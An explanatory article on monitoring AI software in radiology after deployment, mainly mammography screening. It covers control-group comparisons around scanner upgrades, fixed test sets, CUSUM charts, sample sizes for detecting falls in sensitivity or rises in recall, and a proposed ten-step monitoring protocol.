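The subtraction assumes that the upgraded units would also have risen by one point without the upgrade. The service can check this by plotting the earlier months, when the two groups should have moved up and down together. It should also check that staff didn't change which women they sent to which machine. If a hospital starts sending women with dense breasts to its newest machine, the 17 points include the effect of dense breasts.

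The design is strongest when the upgrades happen on different dates, as in Aberdeen, because each machine is a control until its own upgrade. If a manufacturer updates every machine on one night, the service has no machines left to use as controls. It can then compare against other services, or against the recall rate of a human reader who doesn't see the AI's output. The reader's rate is a good control for changes in the patients, but it might also change if the new images were harder for people to interpret, so a rise in both the AI's and the reader's recall rates needs more investigation.

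### Running the same cases on every version

All the comparisons so far require an unchanged AI model. When the vendor releases a new version, a hospital needs to know how the update changed the model's performance before it can interpret later results. The cleanest way to find out is to run every version on the same set of cases with known answers.

The large Norwegian study compared two versions of the AI on the same mammograms. Of the 737 cancers found at screening, 58 moved up to the highest risk score with the new version and 11 dropped out of it. Because the images were the same, the comparison depends only on those 69 changes and is fairly precise. Matching that precision with separate groups of women would have taken about 1,425 cancers in each group, nearly four times as many in total. The new version did no better on the 200 cancers that appeared between screening rounds, giving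 the highest score to 89 compared with the old version's 90.

The UK already uses fixed test sets to assess people. The National Health Service (NHS) requires everyone who reads its breast screening mammograms to take part in a scheme called PERFORMS. *Breast imaging readers' performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme* (Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues, 2025) describes one set of 38 difficult cases, which ten expert radiologists had assessed beforehand. Biopsies had confirmed the cancers, and the normal cases had three years of normal follow-up. Because the answers are known in advance, there is no label delay.

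RSNA's *AI Performs Comparably to Human Readers of Mammograms* reports that Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham used these sets to compare an AI product with human readers. Researchers have since run two consecutive versions of one product on ten sets totaling 600 cases. The older version had an AUC of 0.93 and the newer one 0.94, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A fixed set cannot detect a change in the images, because it contains none of the new ones. If Aberdeen had kept a set of mammograms from before the scanner update, Mia would have scored them exactly as before, even in the week its recall rate tripled. But because an unchanged model should give the same images the same scores, apart from rounding, a hospital that runs a few stored cases every week will notice if a vendor has updated the product without telling anyone.

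Scores on such a set also don't carry over to ordinary screening, because the cases are deliberately hard. The typical reader in the six-country study recalled 78% of the breasts with cancer. The 38 cases included 18 such breasts, so one extra miss lowers sensitivity by almost six points. A hospital that builds its own set should not share it with the vendor, who might tune the next version to it.

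### Silent running and random audit

Running the software silently for a few months before anyone uses it gives the hospital a baseline for later comparisons. The baseline comes from live images, so it reflects any faults in how images reach the software. Radiologists' reports are also still independent of the software's output during this period. Lee and colleagues recommend a silent stage before clinical use. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue for local evaluation more generally in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, which introduces CANAIRI, a collaboration on trials of this kind.

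Radiologists' reports are no longer independent of the software once radiologists start to see its output. A hospital can preserve some of that independence by hiding the output for a random one in 20 examinations until the radiologist has written a first opinion. These patients still benefit from the software, a few minutes later, and the department gets a steady supply of reports that the software has not influenced.

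Cases that the software doesn't flag are the hardest to check, because some of its misses will come to light if a radiologist reads every image anyway, but none will if nobody reads the unflagged ones. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, discuss software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. European rules already allow one such product, but UK radiation law still requires a person to sign each report. They point out that radiologists can no longer find errors in the usual way, by reviewing a colleague's reports. They suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the software called normal.

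The audit has to be large to detect a fall in sensitivity. Suppose that 2,000 of every 10,000 X-rays are abnormal, and that the software finds 99% of them and clears half of the normal ones. It then clears about 4,020 X-rays, of which 20, or 0.5%, are abnormal. If its sensitivity falls to 97%, the share of cleared X-rays that are abnormal rises to 1.5%. To detect that rise reliably, radiologists would have to read about 1,550 cleared X-rays in each period. For a department that takes 10,000 X-rays a year and compares one year with the next, that is nearly 40% of the reading that the software was meant to save.

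Audits are even less efficient in screening, where cancer is much rarer. In the earlier mammography example, the software left 9,425 of 10,000 women unflagged, and 20 of them had cancer. An audit of one in ten would find two of these cancers on average. If it found two, the hospital would multiply by ten, add the 80 cancers that the software had flagged, and correctly estimate the software's sensitivity as 80%. But the audit could by chance find none or five, and the estimate would then be 100% or 62%. Waiting for cancers to appear in the cancer registry is slower but finds far more of the misses.

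### How many cases each comparison needs

The usual formula for comparing two proportions, p₁ before and p₂ after, gives the number of cases needed in each period:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 to 80% power, so the test would detect a real change of this size four times in five. For a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or 196 cancers. At a prevalence of 0.8%, a service has to screen 24,500 women in each period to find that many.

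| Change to detect | Cases needed per period | Women screened per period |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, 90% to 80% | 196 cancers | 24,500 |
| Sensitivity, 90% to 85% | 683 cancers | 85,400 |
| Recall rate, 10% to 13% | 1,800 women, no labels | 1,800 |
| Recall rate, 10% to 28% | 71 women, no labels | 71 |

Aberdeen screened about 18,600 women a year, so it would need 16 months of screening in each period to detect the ten-point fall in sensitivity and more than four and a half years to detect the five-point fall. Detecting a jump in the recall rate as large as Aberdeen's would take 71 women, whom one machine can screen in a few days.

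Adding controls increases the number of cancers needed to measure a change in sensitivity, because difference-in-differences requires estimates for four groups instead of two. Detecting the same ten-point fall takes about 340 cancers in each group, or some 1,350 in total, compared with 392 for the simple comparison of two periods. A single service will rarely have that many, so the design is realistic for sensitivity only in a national programme or a large group of hospitals.

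Hospitals can therefore watch the recall rate closely but will learn about sensitivity late. Still, the change that caused the best-documented failure is among those that can be measured quickly.

### Charts that add up small changes

Recall rates vary from week to week even without a specific cause. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) distinguishes this common-cause variation from special-cause variation, which has a specific origin that staff can look for. A control chart plots a statistic over time with limits for normal variation and raises an alarm when the statistic crosses a limit. Wider limits produce fewer false alarms but delay detection of a real change.

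The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is good at finding small changes that persist. It adds up each day's deviation from the target, after subtracting an allowance:

S_high(i) = max(0, S_high(i − 1) + x_i − μ₀ − K)

S_low(i) = max(0, S_low(i − 1) + μ₀ − K − x_i)

Here x_i is the measurement on day i, μ₀ is its normal average, and K is the allowance. The chart raises an alarm when either sum exceeds a limit H. A common choice is to set K at half the standard deviation of the daily measurement and H at four or five standard deviations. Each sum returns to zero instead of going negative, so a long stable period doesn't delay detection of a later shift.

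Suppose a service screens 100 women a day and the software's recall rate is normally 10%. The daily rate then has a standard deviation of three percentage points, so K is 1.5 points and H is 12 points. On day 4, the true rate rises to about 14%.

| Day | Recall rate | S_high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 9% | 0 |
| 4 | 14% | 2.5 |
| 5 | 13% | 4.0 |
| 6 | 15% | 7.5 |
| 7 | 12% | 8.0 |
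| 8 | 14% | 10.5 |
| 9 | 13% | 12.0 |
| 10 | 15% | 15.5 |

The sum passed 12 on day 10, a week after the change. No single day was unusual, since a service would see a rate of 15% or more on about one ordinary day in 15. If the rate had jumped to 28%, the sum would have been 16.5 after one day.

FDA researchers Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2024) tested the chart in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, using 12,800 mammography examinations of women without cancer from Emory University's public collection. They ran a prize-winning cancer detection model on 100 examinations per simulated day. After 60 days, they began passing the images through a noise-removing filter, as a clinic might after changing its software. The model's specificity rose from 83.7% to 87.6%, or about 1.5 standard deviations of the daily figure. They repeated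 this 1,000 times with different settings, where k and h are K and H measured in standard deviations.

| k | h | Average days to detect the change | Average days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.1 | 285 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.1 | 990 |
| 1 | 4 | 7.1 | 14,979 |
| 1 | 5 | 8.9 | No false alarms |

A false alarm every 285 days may be acceptable for one chart, but a department with a separate chart for each of ten machines would get one about every month. That department should probably choose the second row, which delays detection by only a day.

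Specificity rose in this test, but the change may not have been an improvement. If the filter lowered every score by the same amount on the bell curves used earlier, sensitivity would have fallen from about 85% to 80%. The researchers monitored specificity because the collection had too few cancers to monitor sensitivity, and any hospital will have the same difficulty.

The journal version, *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis Using CUSUM* (2026), tracks the share of examinations that the model classifies as negative, which can be calculated without knowing the correct diagnoses. The CUSUM chart detected a change of 1.5 standard deviations in five days on average, with 293 days between false alarms. At about 40 examinations a day, the expected number of false alarms in 60 days is close to zero. Prathapan has also presented AIM-CU, a tool that calculates the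 chart's settings from the false-alarm rate a hospital will accept.

These tests cover abrupt changes and assume that the hospital already knows the normal average and spread. Estimating them requires an initial period in which nothing is wrong. If the hospital starts its chart just after an unnoticed scanner update, the faulty state will become the chart's baseline.

Charts can also track the images themselves. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) charted how closely each day's images resembled a reference collection. In simulations, the chart detected the change at once when other kinds of X-ray replaced chest X-rays, and within a day when children's X-rays replaced adults'. Those are large changes. The sharpening that disturbed the AI in Aberdeen is a much harder test, because Mackenzie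 and colleagues describe it as hardly visible to the human eye.

A change in the patient population can affect performance much more in one dataset than in another. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used CUSUM charts to track a simulated shift in patient age. In the Emory dataset, even a slight increase in the share of women aged 80 or over quickly lowered sensitivity. In the Radiological Society of North America dataset, the losses were small.

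### Monitoring several hospitals without moving their images

A hospital with few patients could learn more by pooling its results with those of others. In federated monitoring, each hospital processes its own images and shares only summaries. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reports a simulation of this at two NHS trusts in the UK, where two commercial products read 898 archived chest X-rays at one trust and 564 at the other.

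The researchers used a risk-adjusted CUSUM chart, which accounts for some patients being more likely to be flagged than others. A statistical model first used age and sex to estimate each patient's probability p of a positive result. The chart then added a score measuring how much better each patient's result fitted a doubling of the odds of a positive result than no change. The score is log(2/(1 + p)) for a positive result and −log(1 + p) for a negative one. When p is 10%, a positive result adds 0.60 and a negative one subtracts 0.10. When p is 50%, a positive result adds only 0.29 because it is less surprising.

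Most findings were stable. One product gave three signals, including more frequent reports of airspace opacity, and the other gave one. This is weak evidence of drift, because the researchers allowed each chart a 5% chance of a false alarm and did not correct for the number of charts. If each product reported 20 findings, with separate charts for increases and decreases, there would be 80 charts and about four false alarms by chance.

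The researchers also flagged 78 of the 898 images as unusual. They had set the cut-off just above the 90th percentile of the same images. A cut-off set this way flags a little under 10% of any collection, so the 78 are not a sign that the images had changed. The flagged images were still useful, since most had problems such as poor positioning that staff could correct.

At the second trust, four radiologists in training became more likely to accept the software's results over ten sessions, with the fitted probability rising from about 70% to 83%. They may have been learning when to trust the software or becoming less critical. Either way, a hospital that measured accuracy by agreement with radiologists would have seen the software appear to improve.

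The most useful lesson may be about data retention. The platform kept its raw data for only 30 days, and the researchers extracted the second trust's data after that, so they could analyse the images and outputs from only one of the two trusts. The study shows that the system can run at two trusts, but not that the charts would catch a real fault, since the researchers didn't introduce any.

### Should local tests replace external ones?

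Youssef and colleagues propose replacing external validation entirely with repeated local validation. They argue, in part, that vendors increasingly update individual installations, so the version tested elsewhere soon differs from the one a hospital uses. In *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, Bennett, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report growing calls for each clinic to test heart-ultrasound software before use and to keep checking it.

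Others think external tests are indispensable. *From bedside to bench*, a 2026 article on clinical prediction research, says any tool that will be used outside the setting where it was developed needs them. It also accepts that no tool is ever fully validated and that the tests must be repeated as patients and care change. *Utility of artificial intelligence in predicting clinical outcomes of angiographic procedures*, also from 2026, gives the main reason for external tests, which is that without outside patients, researchers can't tell whether a model has learned about disease or about one institution's coding habits and image processing.

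A local test can't replace an external one for finding shortcuts, because a shortcut like the hip-fracture model's can keep working at the same hospital for years. An external test might expose it before anyone buys the product.

The other objection is practical. According to the FAMOS researchers, many institutions lack the digital infrastructure and specialist staff that monitoring requires. A single service may also find too few cancers to detect a change quickly. One that screens 5,000 women a year finds about 40 cancers, so it would need almost five years of data from each of the two periods it compares to detect a ten-point fall in sensitivity. Ten such services that pooled their counts would need six months per period. Pooling helps detect a problem that affects all the services, such as one caused by a new version of the AI, but it can hide a fault at one of them. If sensitivity fell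 from 90% to 60% at one of the ten, the pooled figure would fall only to 87%.

Lee and colleagues take a middle position and would match the evidence to where the software will be used, with silent validation for a model that stays in the hospital that built it and external tests for one that moves elsewhere. That seems right, but most hospitals buy their software, and every buyer is an outside site. For a commercial product, an external test should help hospitals decide whether to consider buying it, and local tests should measure how it performs at each hospital and whether that changes. Youssef and colleagues are right that no external test, however large, can measure local performance over time, but their call to replace external tests goes too far, because those tests can still help hospitals choose products to consider.

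The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because each hospital's local test is also an external test for the developer. If hospitals published their local results with the dates, scanner models and software versions, they would provide the comparison across sites and dates that nobody has yet assembled for most products.

### A protocol for one mammography product

This protocol combines the designs and applies them to a hypothetical screening service. The service screens 20,000 women a year on six machines of the same model, or about 64 women per machine per week. One AI product acts as the second reader, alongside a human reader who doesn't see its output. The AI's normal recall rate is 10%, and 0.8% of the women have cancer.

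1. **Responsibility and records.** In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, the Royal College of Radiologists advises departments to name one person responsible for monitoring, who reports regularly to the clinical director, and to involve medical physicists and IT staff. For every examination, the service stores the score, the AI version, the threshold, the machine, its software version, its processing settings and its dose level. It keeps these records for at least six years, which is long enough to cover two three-yearly screening rounds.

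2. **Archive test.** Before buying, the service runs the product on three consecutive years of its own mammograms, old enough for later cancers to have appeared. That gives 60,000 examinations and about 480 cancers, enough to detect a ten-point fall in sensitivity between the first half and the second. It plots the recall rate by month for each machine, and marks the date of every software update. It also runs the product on the latest year, for recall rate only.

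3. **Fixed set.** From the archive, the service sets aside 200 cancers and 800 normal examinations that it never shows to the vendor. It runs a few dozen of them every week to confirm that the scores are identical.

4. **Silent running.** For three months, the AI reads every new examination and nobody sees the result. Each machine contributes about 830 examinations, which gives its baseline recall rate to within about two percentage points. The period produces only about 40 cancers, so it can't confirm the sensitivity from the archive test. It does reveal whether images are failing to reach the software.

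5. **Weekly charts.** After the AI goes live, the service keeps a CUSUM chart of the recall rate for each machine. With 64 women a week, the standard deviation is 3.75 points, so the allowance is 1.9 and the limit is 19. A jump from 10% to 28% triggers an alarm within two weeks, and a rise to 13% takes about four months. The six charts together should give at most about one false alarm a year. A separate chart follows the share of examinations that return no result.

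6. **Response to an alarm.** Staff check for an unannounced AI update with the fixed set, then for changes in the machine's software or settings, then for changes in the women's ages and in the human reader's recall rate. They don't move the threshold until they know the cause, since a correction such as prediction alignment is only safe if the patients haven't changed. If a machine's AI recall rate exceeds 20% over two weeks, a second human reader replaces the AI on that machine until staff have solved the problem.

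7. **Scanner updates.** The service updates one machine first and runs the AI silently on its images for four weeks, with the other five machines as controls. A tripled recall rate will be obvious after about a week. After four weeks, the difference-in-differences estimate is accurate to about seven points either way, which is enough to decide whether the new software needs its own threshold before the other machines get it.

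8. **AI updates.** The service runs the old and new versions on the fixed set. If the new version gained and lost cancers at the same rates as in Norway, about 16 of the 200 would move up to the highest score and three would drop out of it, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. Both versions then read all new examinations for a month, with only the old one in use. The new version gets its own baseline and its own charts, and the service never joins them to the old ones.

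9. **Sensitivity.** Every 15 months, the service has about 196 new cancers. It first calculates the share of screen-detected cancers that the AI flagged, which it knows within weeks. It calculates the full sensitivity three years later, when the cancers that appeared between screening rounds are in the registry, and compares periods only when their follow-up is equally long. If two neighbouring services of the same size share their counts, each period shortens to five months.

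10. **Unflagged cases.** While a person reads every mammogram, the registry is a better source of missed cancers than a random audit. If the service later lets the AI clear low-scoring women alone, it starts to send a random sample of them to radiologists, mixed in with ordinary cases so that the readers don't know which they are. It calculates the size of that sample before the change, and subtracts the reading time from the savings that justified it.
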